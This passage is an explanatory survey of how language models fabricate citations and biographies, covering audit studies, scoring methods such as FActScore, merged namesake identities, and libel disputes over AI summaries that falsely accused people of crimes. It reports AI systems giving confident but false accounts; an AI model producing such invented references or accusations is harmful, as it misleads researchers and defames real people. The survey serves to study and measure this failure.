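If the title matches a real paper, the tester compares the rest of the citation with that paper's record. Topaz and colleagues accepted an author list if its names matched the start of the true list, in order, by surname and first initial. A list cut short with "et al." could pass, but a list with a correct first author and invented coauthors failed.

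Finally, the tester looks up the identifier, such as a DOI (a permanent code for a publication) or a PubMed number, and reads the page it leads to, because a working identifier can belong to a different paper. One model gave the exact title of a published study of fat tissue and heart disease but the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper.

Each reference then falls into one of four classes, and refusals need a separate count.

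| Class | What the search finds | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | All the parts belong to one paper | The model has stored the reference |
| Real work, wrong details | The title is real, but other parts don't match | The model has stored part of the reference |
| Real author, invented title | No such paper, but a named author works in the field | Partial familiarity with the author, or a well-known name used as filler |
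| Wholly invented | Neither the paper nor the authors | The model had only the topic to go on |

An author should count as real only if that person works in the field, because a common name will always match somebody.

Published classifications often merge the two middle classes. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, Ansari (2026) classified 100 invented references from papers accepted by NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, judging 66 to have no connection with any real work and 27 to mix real and invented parts. The 27 include both real titles with false authors and real authors with false titles, so the study can't show how common each error is. Ansari was the only person to classify the references.

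### A paper the physicist did not write

Suppose a tester asks for a paper by the physicist who appears on forty author lists. The assistant cites a 2016 paper on calibrating pixel detectors at low temperatures, with two coauthors, a respected instrumentation journal and a DOI. No index lists the title, and the DOI leads to an unrelated paper. But the physicist is real, the journal publishes such work, and both coauthors have appeared with her on a dozen real papers. The reference therefore belongs in the category of real authors with invented titles.

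The assistant could have learned everything it got right from forty author lists, but learning which titles go with her name would be much harder. Later papers usually cite a large collaboration by its first author and "et al.", so her name and a paper's title may appear together only in the paper itself and in full bibliographic records.

The coauthors are the best evidence that the assistant had learned something about her. If it had never seen her name, it could have picked two of her real colleagues only by naming prominent detector physicists and getting lucky. The tester can check for this kind of guessing by asking for papers by invented physicists and seeing whether the same two coauthors turn up.

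This control matters because the question supplied her name. Any false title the assistant gives will therefore be attributed to a real author, even if the assistant has never seen her name before.

The same class of citation can have another cause when the model chooses the author itself. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared author names in references to nonexistent papers with author names in similar real references. Names in references to nonexistent papers were 22% less likely to match a real author profile, but the researchers who did match had 69% more publications and 58% more citations than those in the real references. A model that credits an invented title to a famous researcher probably knows that person fairly well, as Claude 3.5 Haiku presumably did when it credited Andrej Karpathy with somebody else's paper. This class therefore suggests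 partial familiarity mainly when the author is little known.

A citation can also credit a real paper to prominent people in its field who didn't write it. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) describes one in the computing education literature, with a real title and the correct venue but none of the right authors.

### How often models invent references

In 2023, Walters and Wilder had ChatGPT write short literature reviews on 42 topics and checked all 636 references. GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its references and GPT-4 invented 18%. Of the references to real works, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's contained substantive errors.

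The same year, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues tested whether a model can tell that it has invented a reference. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, they asked models directly whether a reference existed and, several times in separate conversations, who wrote it. Models often named the correct authors for real references but tended to give different authors each time for invented ones.

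Xu and colleagues' results also suggest that repetition works better than asking directly. They asked 13 models from 2024 and 2025 for references in 40 areas of computer science. In repeated runs, a model's real references recurred much more often than its invented ones, with average stability scores of 0.58 and 0.23. But when the researchers showed the models 100 references and asked whether each was valid, the answers were right only 38% of the time on average, worse than guessing. The models accepted 30% of the valid references and caught 46% of the invalid ones. These 100 references came from the researchers' audit of published papers, so some may have been unusually hard to judge.

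Newer models still invent many references. Topaz and colleagues took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each, and asked 26 models released between 2023 and 2026 to supply the missing one without web search. Of 24,518 replies, 55% named a paper that the researchers could not find. For the five models released in 2026, 35% of replies did so, and only 32% had every part right.

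These passages may be harder than average. In 50 of the 69, the published reference that the researchers removed was itself invented, so perhaps no real paper fitted the text. The researchers adjusted for differences in the mix of passages each model saw, but the results still don't show how often models would invent references for ordinary passages.

Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest rate of invention per request, 10%, largely because it declined 52% of requests. It invented 21% of the references it did supply, a higher share than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model that rarely declined and invented 13%. Only one other model, Claude Haiku 4.5, declined a substantial share of requests (15%).

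In Xu and colleagues' tests, the rate of invented citations ranged from 14% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 95% for a small model from Tencent, with GPT-5 at 51%. The rate also rose with the publication year the model gave, from 28% for references dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Recent papers have had little time to collect citations, and many came out after the models' training data ended.

### Citation counts and the parts a model learns

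Niimi tested whether models reproduce often-cited papers more accurately. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, suggested five papers on each of 20 computer science topics, and Niimi looked them up by hand. Of the 100 references, 15 were fully correct, 68 named a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 were invented. For 81 references to real papers, Niimi scored how similar the model's version was in meaning to the true record. The score had a correlation of 0.75 with the logarithm of the paper's citation count.

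The first version of *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (Niimi, 2025) estimated that the model starts to recall references from memory at roughly 100 citations and reproduces them almost word for word above about 1,000. These thresholds are rough because they come from one model, one field and 81 references. The similarity score is also lenient, since a reference with invented coauthors and an invented journal could still score 0.80.

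A second comparison in the study, based on citation counts, is weaker than it looks. Niimi gave correct references 2 points, partly correct ones 1 and invented ones 0, then split all 100 at the median citation count. The upper half averaged 1.24 and the lower half 0.73. But a paper that doesn't exist has no citations, so all 17 invented references presumably fell in the lower half. Without them, that half would average 1.09, and most of the gap would disappear.

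The model's titles and first authors became more accurate even at fairly modest citation counts, but its coauthors and journal names stayed almost entirely wrong until a paper had about 1,000 citations. Niimi's explanation is that people often mention a paper's title and first author, but rarely print the full author list or the journal outside a reference list.

Topaz and colleagues found the same weakness in a larger sample. When a model named a real paper with a working identifier, it got the journal right 97% of the time and the year right 96% of the time, but the author list right only 52% of the time. In the incorrect lists, the first author was typically right and the rest were made up. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found real papers in 78% and 77% of their replies, but Opus got the author list right for 79% of these papers and Sonnet for only 29%.

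This helps explain Li and Shi's finding that citations are a poor guide to whether a model recognizes a researcher. Each new citation repeats the paper's title and first author but often leaves out the other authors. A model could therefore know the title of a famous paper from the physicist's collaboration without connecting it to her.

Niimi also found no relationship between how often a paper was cited and whether the model got its year right, and concluded that models guess the year from the period when a topic was most active. The wrong years may instead come from the prompt, which asked for "recent" papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four faulty references that Niimi prints as examples are dated 2023, although the real papers came out between 2020 and 2022. In Topaz and colleagues' study, models had to fill a gap in a given passage and usually got the year right.

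A model can miscite even a very famous paper if the paper resembles another one. For a paper on generative adversarial networks with 19,612 citations, GPT-4.1 listed the first six authors correctly but gave the title as "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". Niimi suggests that the model merged similar records. The added words are the subtitle of a well-known survey of another subject by Yoshua Bengio, who also co-wrote the adversarial networks paper, so the error looks more like a misleading association than partial familiarity.

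*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan et al., 2026) checked 108,000 references from nine open models. When a model wrote 15 references at a time, it got the authors right in 3 to 13% of them and the title right in 11 to 40%. Accuracy depended on the number of references but not on citation style. One Qwen model got 57% of titles right when it wrote 5 references and 33% when it wrote 15. Comparisons between half-known and invented researchers should therefore use the same number of references for both.

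Chen and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of Qwen2.5-32B to detect errors in each part of a reference. Each probe detected errors in its own part with an AUROC of 0.81 to 0.92, but did little better than chance on the other parts. At least in this model, a probe trained to check titles is therefore of little use for checking authors.

### Why identifiers differ from names

A model can guess a plausible name from a person's field or nationality, but an identifier is hard to guess because it is nearly arbitrary and one wrong digit makes it useless. A correct identifier is therefore strong evidence that the model has stored the reference. A wrong one is much weaker evidence that the model doesn't know the paper, since a model can know a paper well without knowing its number. In 12% of the replies Topaz and colleagues collected, the title was real but no identifier led to the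 paper.

Some made-up identifiers lead to real papers by chance. PubMed and the preprint server arXiv number their records in sequence, so a plausible number often matches an existing record. One of Ansari's cases is an invented paper, dated 2021, on training models with few examples. Its arXiv number begins with 2107, which correctly encodes July 2021, but the number belongs to a paper with a different title and authors. The model had apparently learned the numbering format without storing a number for this reference.

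Studies disagree about how hard it is for models to get identifiers such as DOIs right. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) sums up earlier work as showing that the DOI is the least accurate part of a reference. In Chen and colleagues' data, author names were the least accurate part, and Qwen2.5-32B got 54% of its DOIs right but only 40% of its titles. At least 13% of its references were therefore scored as having the right DOI but the wrong title. Chen and colleagues looked up references by DOI whenever they had one, so they may have given credit for DOIs that belonged to other papers.

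Medical codes are a cleaner test, because the model only has to produce the identifier. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 read 68 hospital discharge summaries and assigned SNOMED CT codes to the medical terms in them. When the models had no search tool, 11 to 19% of the codes they wrote did not exist in the current US edition. When each distinct code was counted once, the share was 19 to 55%.

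The study found almost no correlation (−0.04) between how common a concept is in discharge summaries and how often models invent its code. Discharge summaries name conditions in words and rarely print their codes, so this result doesn't rule out an effect of how often models have seen the codes themselves. Many of the terms with the most invented codes were abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW, which doctors write constantly. The models have surely seen these terms many times, but they may hardly ever have seen them beside their SNOMED codes, just as the forty author lists never give the physicist's university.

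The researchers didn't measure how often each code itself appeared in the training data, which would be a better predictor. They found that models invented codes slightly more often for more specific concepts (a correlation of 0.09), which probably appear in less text.

An invented SNOMED code is easy to catch because the last digit of a real one is a check digit calculated from the others. About one in ten codes made of random digits would pass this test. In the study's tables, 96 to 99% of the distinct nonexistent codes broke the format rules, almost always because the check digit was wrong, although its conclusion gives the share as about a third. The researchers work for a company that sells a competing system, which they also used to label the data. That could distort their comparisons of accuracy, but not the count of codes that don't exist.

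### Invented references in published papers

Audits of published papers show that many invented references survive human checking. Sakai and colleagues searched the papers of three major language-processing conferences and found at least one invented reference in 20 papers from 2024 (0.3%) and 275 from 2025 (2.6%). These are minimum figures, because the researchers checked only references that mentioned certain venues.

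In medicine, an audit by Topaz and others found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 papers. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), the share of papers with an invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in early 2026. The audit covered only references with a DOI or PubMed number, so it would have missed invented references with neither. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* counted 3 invented references in the 2025 proceedings of the field's main symposium and 17 in the 2026 proceedings.

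Some untraceable references come from ordinary error rather than language models. Xu and colleagues found invalid references in 0.9% of conference papers from 2020 to 2024, a period that began well before ChatGPT, and in 1.6% of those from 2025. Zhao and colleagues tried to match 111 million references with real papers. They treated the share they could not match before 2023 as ordinary error and attributed the later increase to language models. Assuming that the trend up to August continued, they estimated about 147,000 invented references for 2025 in four large collections. When bioRxiv preprints were later published in journals, 85% of their untraceable references remained.

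Such audits can't show how often models invent references, because nobody knows how many AI-suggested references authors checked and deleted. They also can't show what share of the invented references comes from a model's partial familiarity with a name. The auditors don't know which model an author used or what the author asked, and references that survived editing are probably more plausible than the deleted ones.

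A model may also learn an invented reference from something people wrote. One of the fakes in Ansari's sample had already appeared in the first version of another research group's preprint. This seems uncommon. When Topaz and colleagues gave models the passages that had contained an invented reference, the models rarely produced anything like it, and the average similarity between the old and new titles was only 0.34.

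### Invented court cases

Lawyers have the same problem with court decisions. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York, two lawyers filed a brief that cited several decisions ChatGPT had made up, and the judge fined them and their firm $5,000. American lawyers identify a decision by its volume and page in a published series, much as a DOI identifies a paper. The volume and page given for one of the fake decisions led to an unrelated decision.

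In *Large Legal Fictions*, Dahl, Magesh and colleagues (2024) asked language models specific questions about randomly chosen US federal cases, such as which court decided a case or who wrote the opinion. GPT-4 gave false answers 58% of the time and Llama 2 88% of the time. The models did better on Supreme Court cases than on cases from district courts, the lowest federal courts, and better on prominent cases than on little-cited ones.

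Niimi found this pattern for scientific papers, but all the cases were real, so the study has no baseline of invented ones.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI tools. It is useful for finding examples, but it can't be used to calculate an error rate. It includes only filings in which somebody noticed the problem, and nobody counts how many filings lawyers prepare with AI.

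### What search changes

A model with a search tool can copy a reference from an index instead of recalling it. In the medical-code study, researchers gave the models the five closest official codes for each term and asked them to choose one. This almost eliminated invented codes. GPT-5.2 produced none, and the two Claude models produced one each.

But the models then often chose a real code that was wrong. Their F1 score, which combines the share of their codes that were right with the share of the correct codes they found, fell from 44–61% to 19–23%. The correct code may often have been missing from the five candidates. A wrong but real code is harder to catch than an invented one, because it passes the check-digit test and appears in the official list.

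Web search doesn't reliably prevent models from inventing references. Xu and colleagues found that turning on web search and step-by-step reasoning together had no consistent effect on how often 13 models invented references. Zhao and colleagues found that invented references in scientific papers rose most steeply from mid-2024, and they suggest that AI search and research assistants may have contributed. A model with a search tool may not use it for every reference.

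A model that finds the right paper can still make errors if it writes the citation from memory, and they would most likely be in the author list. Topaz and colleagues therefore recommend that the search tool supply the complete record. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* describes a tool called clibib, which fetches finished citation entries from the server behind Zotero, a program for managing references.

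A paper with a complete record may still not support the sentence that cites it. Topaz and colleagues did not test for this, because judging it takes an expert. A search tool could also return a paper by someone who has the same name as the half-known physicist. Every detail of the reference would be correct, so checking the reference alone would not reveal the mistake.

Search results can also contain invented papers. Google Scholar creates entries for works that appear only in other papers' reference lists, and Xu and colleagues found one such entry for a paper that doesn't exist. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as valid if Google Scholar showed several papers citing the same title, so their method would miss an invented reference that several papers had copied. To be sure a paper exists, a tester has to find the paper itself or check the contents page of the journal issue that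 supposedly published it.

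## Checking biographies for invented details and merged identities

A biography is harder to check than a reference because no index lists the facts about someone like the physicist. Some of the false details may also be true of another person with the same name, so a quick search can seem to confirm them. The tester therefore has to establish whom the biography is about before checking its details.

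### Marking each claim

The tester splits the biography into claims that are each either true or false, so "born in Trieste in 1986" becomes two. Each claim gets one of four labels: true of this person, true of a namesake, typical of such people but unsupported, or true of nobody.

A vague claim can fit several people, so the tester first checks the subject's own records, such as a CV or a staff page, and looks for namesakes only if those don't support the claim. If no namesake fits either, the tester looks up whatever the claim mentions. The claim is typical if it mentions, for example, a real university that appears in many physicists' biographies, and true of nobody if it mentions a prize that no institution has ever awarded.

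Suppose a physicist shares her name with a swimmer. A tester turns off web search, asks a chat assistant for a short biography of the physicist, and compares the reply with both women's records.

| Claim in the biography | What the tester finds | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Works on particle detectors | Her staff page agrees | True of this person |
| Has co-authored dozens of papers | She is on forty author lists | True of this person |
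| Born in Trieste | The swimmer's birthplace | True of a namesake |
| Born in 1986 | The swimmer's birth year | True of a namesake |
| Swam for Italy | The swimmer did | True of a namesake |
| Took her doctorate at Heidelberg | She took it at Bologna | Typical but unsupported |
| Then joined a national laboratory | Nothing in her records | Typical but unsupported |
| Won a European calibration medal in 2018 | No such medal exists | True of nobody |

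Two of the eight claims are true of the physicist. A checker who accepted anything that was true of somebody with her name would pass five. The two correct claims are weak evidence that the assistant has learned anything about her, because it could have guessed both from the word "physicist" in the question.

Her CV contradicts the claim about Heidelberg. It doesn't mention a national laboratory, but she may still have spent a year at one. The tester should note whether the records contradict a claim or only omit it, since an obscure person's records leave out many true things. Asking the assistant for biographies of invented physicists shows which details it usually adds as filler.

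Some claims can't be checked separately. If a biography wrongly says that someone worked at Heidelberg and adds that they built a cooling system there, the second claim is false because the first is. Counting both as errors would count one wrong guess twice.

### Scoring biographies by the share of supported claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the version of this method that most later work on biographies builds on. They asked three commercial systems for biographies of 183 people who had Wikipedia articles. InstructGPT and ChatGPT answered from memory, while Perplexity AI searched the web first. Annotators split each biography into claims, averaging between 26 and 41 depending on the system, and others marked each claim as supported by English Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. Splitting was necessary because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported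 and unsupported information.

A biography's FActScore is the number of supported claims divided by the number of all claims. A system's score is the average over the biographies it wrote, so refusals don't count. Among the claims the systems made, the marks came out as follows:

| System | Requests declined | Supported (FActScore) | Not supported | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 0.5% | 42.5% | 43.4% | 14.1% |
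| ChatGPT | 14.2% | 58.3% | 32.1% | 9.7% |
| Perplexity AI | 9.3% | 71.5% | 12.2% | 16.3% |

The last two columns show why a FActScore is easy to misread. Perplexity scored 71.5%, but more than half of the remaining 28.5% was irrelevant text rather than false claims, and much of that text was copied from search results. For the other two systems, "irrelevant" mostly meant claims that depended on an earlier unsupported one.

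ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people who occurred most often in pretraining text to 16% for the rarest. Kandpal and colleagues found the same decline in accuracy with single questions. Part of ChatGPT's decline may come from the marking, because rare people tend to have short articles, which leave more true claims unsupported. When Min and colleagues reread 30 unsupported claims by Perplexity, 7 were statements that the person's page didn't contain, such as an actor's donations to charity, and 3 were annotators' mistakes. The decline also doesn't show whether false biographies are most common for people the model knows moderately well, because everyone in the sample had an article and the score leaves out refusals.

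Perplexity searches the web, but its score also fell by half between the most common and the rarest people. Its citations did not indicate which sentences were supported, since 36% of the supported sentences and 38% of the unsupported ones had citations.

Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues also had a language model judge each claim against retrieved Wikipedia passages. The best versions came within two percentage points of the human scores but were less reliable on individual claims. By this measure, GPT-4 was about as accurate as ChatGPT, but it made 61 claims per biography, compared with ChatGPT's 37. At equal accuracy, a GPT-4 biography would contain about 65% more false claims. Comparisons of models should report the number of false claims per biography as well as the percentage.

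These systems are long out of date, but the method is still in use. An open-source version, *OpenFActScore* (2025), makes the same assumptions, including that every claim matters equally. A biography with nineteen correct details and one invented murder conviction would score 95%.

### Where the errors fall in a sentence

Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues (2025), in *Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?*, traced false claims to particular words. They took 157 ChatGPT biographies whose claims already had FActScore labels and divided the text into 18,785 short phrases. In "He was born on March 9, 1941, in Ramos Mejia", for example, the date was right and the place was wrong. GPT-4o first labelled the phrases, and the researchers corrected its labels. They call the phrases "entities" and the data set HalluEntity, but many are ordinary words such as "strategic thinking".

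About 15% of the phrases were false, and 36% of the numbers were wrong. Among names, the error rate was lowest for people, at 13.4% of words, while most other kinds of name were wrong more than 30% of the time. The researchers think the rate for people is low because the prompt supplied the subject's name, which the biography then repeated. If half of the names in a biography were the subject's own and always correct, the error rate among the rest would be about 27%. The 13.4% is therefore a poor estimate of how often a model names the wrong teacher, spouse or colleague.

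Errors were also more common toward the end of a sentence. The rate was 9% for the first six words, 25% in the middle and 36% for the last six. English sentences usually start with the subject, often just "she", and put the new information last, as in "She took her doctorate at Heidelberg in 2011". Position may therefore matter mainly because the specific details come late.

Min and colleagues found a similar decline over the length of a whole biography and suggested two reasons. Facts that come early, such as nationality and profession, are also the most common in training text, and an early mistake can lead to later ones. For example, a model that has wrongly placed the physicist in Heidelberg is then likely to name a Heidelberg supervisor.

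A tester who can't check every claim could look for improbable words, which may mark the false ones. Yeh and colleagues had 17 other models score the ChatGPT text for improbability. With Llama 3 8B, plain improbability gave an AUROC of 0.57, barely better than guessing. The best method reached 0.78 by scoring only key words, adjusting for how rare each word is, and treating later words as more suspect when earlier ones were. At its best setting it caught 66% of the false phrases, but 62% of the phrases it flagged were correct. ChatGPT's own probabilities might have been more informative, since the scoring models had not written the text.

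### True claims about two people

Checking a biography claim by claim can miss merged identities. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, asked Llama 2 for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model wrote that he was born in 1936 and died in 1970. The birth year belongs to a swimmer and the year of death to an American football figure of the same name. Wikipedia supports each claim for one of the two men, so the biography gets a FActScore of 100% even though it combines two people.

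Chiang and Lee collected 500 such names from Wikipedia, each shared by an average of 4.6 entries. They gave models five short Wikipedia passages related to each name and told them to write a biography using only those passages. Every passage came with its article's title, which often included a label such as "(Swimmer)", so the models had enough information to tell apart the people who shared a name.

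To score the results, Chiang and Lee changed the FActScore procedure in two ways. They first grouped the claims that a reader would take to be about one person. They then matched each group to the best-fitting Wikipedia entry and checked the whole group against that entry alone. They call the result D-FActScore. Human annotators applied both scores to 100 biographies from each of three models:

| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore | People the text seems to describe | People it draws on |
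|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 94.8% | 78.4% | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Tulu 2 13B | 91.9% | 83.2% | 1.3 | 1.7 |

ChatGPT usually wrote separate biographies for different people, while Llama nearly always wrote a single biography, even when it used facts about two people. Llama was more accurate than Tulu by the old score but less accurate by the new one, because it copied the passages faithfully but combined facts about different people. In a larger automatic comparison, the Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored less than 3 points higher than the one with 13 billion, so size alone helped little.

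The models were reading supplied sources, so these figures don't measure how often identities merge when a model answers from its weights. But even good sources weren't enough to keep namesakes apart, at least for models of that generation.

D-FActScore matches a group of claims to whoever fits them best. In the example above, three claims fit the swimmer and only two fit the physicist, so the software could take the text for a biography of the swimmer and score it at 38% instead of 25%. Before using D-FActScore on a half-known person, a tester who knows whom the question was about should also change it to match the claims to that person.

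### How identities merge

A language model has no unique identifier for each person, only the name and its context. When the context doesn't clearly separate two people with the same name, the model can attribute details about the better-documented one to the other.

The imbalance can be large even when the less-documented person appears more often. Suppose the training text contains the physicist's name 60 times, 40 times in author lists and 20 times in reports about the swimmer, 8 of which give the swimmer's birthplace. The physicist accounts for two thirds of the mentions, but every sentence that connects the name to a birthplace is about the swimmer. A model that learns a birthplace for this name from the text will therefore learn the swimmer's, even when the question is about the physicist.

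Context can keep a model from confusing two people with the same name, as it did for two of the three models that Wang and Song tested on people with a celebrity's exact name. Models can also confuse people who share only a family name. Among the errors that Min and colleagues reread, Perplexity named James II, a seventeenth-century king, as the grandfather of the British politician William Waldegrave. According to Wikipedia, James II was the grandfather of James Waldegrave, the diplomat who first held the family's earldom.

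When no namesake supplies a detail, the model can invent one based on the person's role and field, as it did with the Heidelberg doctorate in the example. It can do this even if it has never seen the name.

When a name and an event often occur together, a model can also connect them but get the person's role wrong. For example, if a reporter covers a murder trial for a year, their name appears above every article, close to words such as "killed" and "sentenced", but the articles rarely mention the reporter's job. A model could learn a strong link between the name and the crime, and only a weak one between the name and the job.

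A tester can check whether a detail is tied to the name or to the person by changing the profession in the question. If the model says that an invented dentist with the physicist's name was born in Trieste and swam for Italy, those details are tied to the name. A merged biography like this is poor evidence that the model is partially familiar with the physicist, who may not appear in its training data at all. The model treats the name as known because the data covers somebody else who has it.

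A tester shouldn't rely on another model to tell namesakes apart. *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transportation research, compared pairs of authors who shared a surname, a first initial and at least two co-authors. Two Claude models, Haiku and Sonnet, saw each pair's names, journals, sample titles and shared co-authors, and judged whether the two were one person. The models agreed on only 157 of 372 pairs, and in 96 of those cases both were unsure. In seven cases both were highly confident that the two authors were the same person, but one of those pairs was two people, whose Korean given names were Jeongheon and Jaeik. They had probably worked in the same group, and their shared co-authors misled both models. The physicist shares dozens of co-authors with her colleagues, so a model is likely to make the same mistake with her.

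Recent work on ambiguous names has mostly studied problems other than merged identities. *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?* (2025) tests whether models recognize that a word refers to a person, using some 60,000 sentences built around real names that are one letter away from the name of a place, a mineral or a bacterium. A model that fails this test might attach a town's history to somebody, but the test doesn't measure whether a model attributes one person's facts to another.

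### Common names and citation counts

Li examined names as one reason models recognize some researchers less than expected from their citations. Li audited 20 computer scientists from machine learning and systems research (areas such as networking and security), choosing people with many or few citations and with high or low recognition. Li recorded whether each one had a personal site, a Wikipedia page, widely used software, tutorials about their work, and a distinctive name.

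Across all 345 researchers, after adjusting for citations, models recognized 22.6% of those with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with uniquely spelled names. The first group covers two-character names and names with a single initial in place of the given name. Li describes this as a halving of recognition but acknowledges that other differences between the groups may contribute. For example, there may be less English text about some researchers in the first group.

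The gap could also come partly from the questions. Li had removed some names that several researchers shared, but a later check still found 59 researchers with an exact namesake at another institution who had at least 100 citations. The comparison of names seems to include these 59. A model asked about one of them might correctly describe the namesake and get no credit. The scoring can't separate this from ignorance, because a refusal and a description of the wrong person both score zero. (Li and Shi's later NameRank score also gives no credit for a wrong-person biography.) So the audit shows that common names are associated with low recognition, but not how often the models merged two people.

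The clearest cases of cited but unrecognized researchers turned out to be errors in the citation database, OpenAlex. In the text, Li counts four systems researchers with many citations and low recognition, and says OpenAlex had credited three of them with papers by namesakes in chemistry, atmospheric science or medicine. One of the three had 45,000 listed citations and a recognition rate of 1%. Li's results table, however, shows only three such researchers and marks two as database errors. The unmarked one, Dan Suciu, has 24,000 citations and a recognition rate of 18%, but his name is not common.

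Li's best individual example is Eric Mitchell, who led the work on a popular method for training chat models and has about 15,000 citations on Google Scholar. Of 140 models, 57% recognized him. Li blames the low figure on a film director and other people who dominate web results for the name. But researchers with at least 10,000 citations in Li's data averaged 59%, so Mitchell's figure is typical for his citation level. It is low only compared with the figures for people known for a very popular tool, which were 86% or higher.

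The main lesson for testers is to match half-known and invented people by how common their names are. If the half-known people mostly have common names and the invented ones have unusual names, a difference in false answers could come from namesakes instead of familiarity. Database errors can also make an obscure researcher with a prolific namesake seem well cited.

### False biographies in court

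A biography that invents a criminal conviction is more likely to lead to a lawsuit than one that invents a doctorate. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits* (2026), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, counted nine libel claims over AI output in United States courts by June 2026. 報新聞's *AI說你犯罪怎麼辦？* (2026), a Taiwanese review of five disputes, gives their status as of mid-November 2026. The table also includes three other American disputes. In the cases still open, the plaintiffs' accounts are allegations.

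| Dispute | Statement the person or company disputes | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hood and OpenAI (Australia) | He went to prison for bribery | Warning letter in 2023, no lawsuit |
| Walters v. OpenAI | He embezzled money from a gun-rights group | OpenAI won in May 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Meta | He took part in the 2021 Capitol riot | Settled in August 2025 |
| Starbuck v. Google | He faced accusations of sexual assault | Google failed to end the case in July 2026 |
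| Wolf River Electric v. Google | The state attorney general was suing the company | Returned to a Minnesota state court in January 2026 |
| Murray v. Alphabet | He faced allegations of sex crimes | Moved to federal court in May 2026 |
| Grybniak v. Google and X | A court found that he committed fraud | Filed by June 2026 |
| Keene v. Google | He is serving a life sentence for murder | Partly allowed to proceed, complaint amended in October 2026 |

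The rulings so far concern law and procedure more than the models. According to Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies*, the judge in the Walters case decided in OpenAI's favour partly because ChatGPT warns that its output may be inaccurate, OpenAI had tried to reduce errors, and the journalist who received the false statement hadn't believed it. Google's loss in July 2026, reported in Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), only lets the Starbuck case continue.

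Brian Hood's case is the best example of a model attaching an event to a name. Hood, an Australian mayor, had exposed a bribery scandal, and ChatGPT described him as one of the people jailed for it. The model evidently connected his name with the right scandal but gave him the wrong role. Milo and Wheeler (2026), in *Who is to blame when AI defames?*, call the dispute a lawsuit and write that it ended in early 2024 after corrections to ChatGPT's output, whereas 報新聞 reports that Hood never sued. The error looks like partial familiarity, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model had also stored his real role and failed to retrieve it.

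An older American case, Battle v. Microsoft, is the clearest example of merged identities. According to the Volokh Conspiracy, it involved merging two unrelated documents about people with similar names. This was a failure to keep sources apart, like the ones Chiang and Lee produced on purpose, so it isn't evidence about what the model had memorized.

James Keene's complaint against Google may involve a related mistake. Keene describes himself as a former FBI operative, and his story became the television series *Black Bird*, in which he befriends a suspected serial killer in prison to obtain a confession. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), he alleges that Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, described him as serving life for the murders of three women and cited a Wikipedia article that did not say this. Google's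 system may have attributed the other man's sentence to Keene. He also alleges that false statements continued until at least late September 2026, more than a year after they began.

In the Walters case, a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarize a legal complaint, and the reply included an accusation that the complaint didn't contain. The reply also made Mark Walters, a radio host known for defending gun rights, an officer of the gun-rights group. His field may have suggested his name, but one reply can't show that. Sergii Grybniak's suits have the least to do with recognition. A US regulator had accused him of fraud, but the court found only that he had sold unregistered securities. He alleges that the AI output presented the accusation as a finding. A system can make that mistake even when it has the relevant documents.

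The public record doesn't show where the disputed claims in the Murray and Wolf River cases came from. *Large Libel Models Strike Again?* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports that Murray, a man from Utah, claims the accusations against him appear only in Google's summary. Even if he is right that no web page accuses him, the system could have taken the accusations from a page about a namesake, made them up as filler, or attached them to his name for some other reason.

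The systems named in Starbuck's suit against Google include Gemma, a family of models whose weights anyone can download. A tester could ask the same version of Gemma about Starbuck, about invented activists with similar profiles, and about an invented person with his name but a different profession. This test would not be possible for the chatbot in his suit against Meta once the company had changed it. Milo and Wheeler report that the false claims about him eventually disappeared from that chatbot's written replies, but its voice feature went on to produce new ones.

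People who find a false biography of themselves usually save a screenshot, which 報新聞 also advises. A screenshot preserves the statement, but a tester also needs the exact question, the date and model version, whether web search was on, several replies to the same question, and replies about a few invented people to diagnose the cause. All of this has to be collected before the company changes the system.

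## Deciding at answer time whether the model knows enough

Sorting errors by cause requires repeating questions, testing control names and checking public records. A company that runs a chat assistant can't do all that for every user question. Within a few seconds, the assistant has to answer from memory, decline, or look the answer up.

The best choice depends on how much harm each outcome does. Suppose a deployer counts a false answer as 10 points of harm, a refusal as 3 and a search as 1, and the assistant still gives a false answer after 10% of searches. Searching then averages 2 points of harm, 1 for the search and 1 for the remaining errors, so answering from memory is better only if the answer is more than 80% likely to be right. If the web holds little about the person and 40% of answers are false even after a search, searching averages 5 points and declining is better.

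### What a familiarity gate lets through

A gate is a rule that uses a score to decide whether the assistant may answer. The simplest gate blocks answers about unfamiliar names. Some models already contain something like this, since Ferrando and colleagues could make them decline to answer by strengthening an internal signal that a name is unfamiliar.

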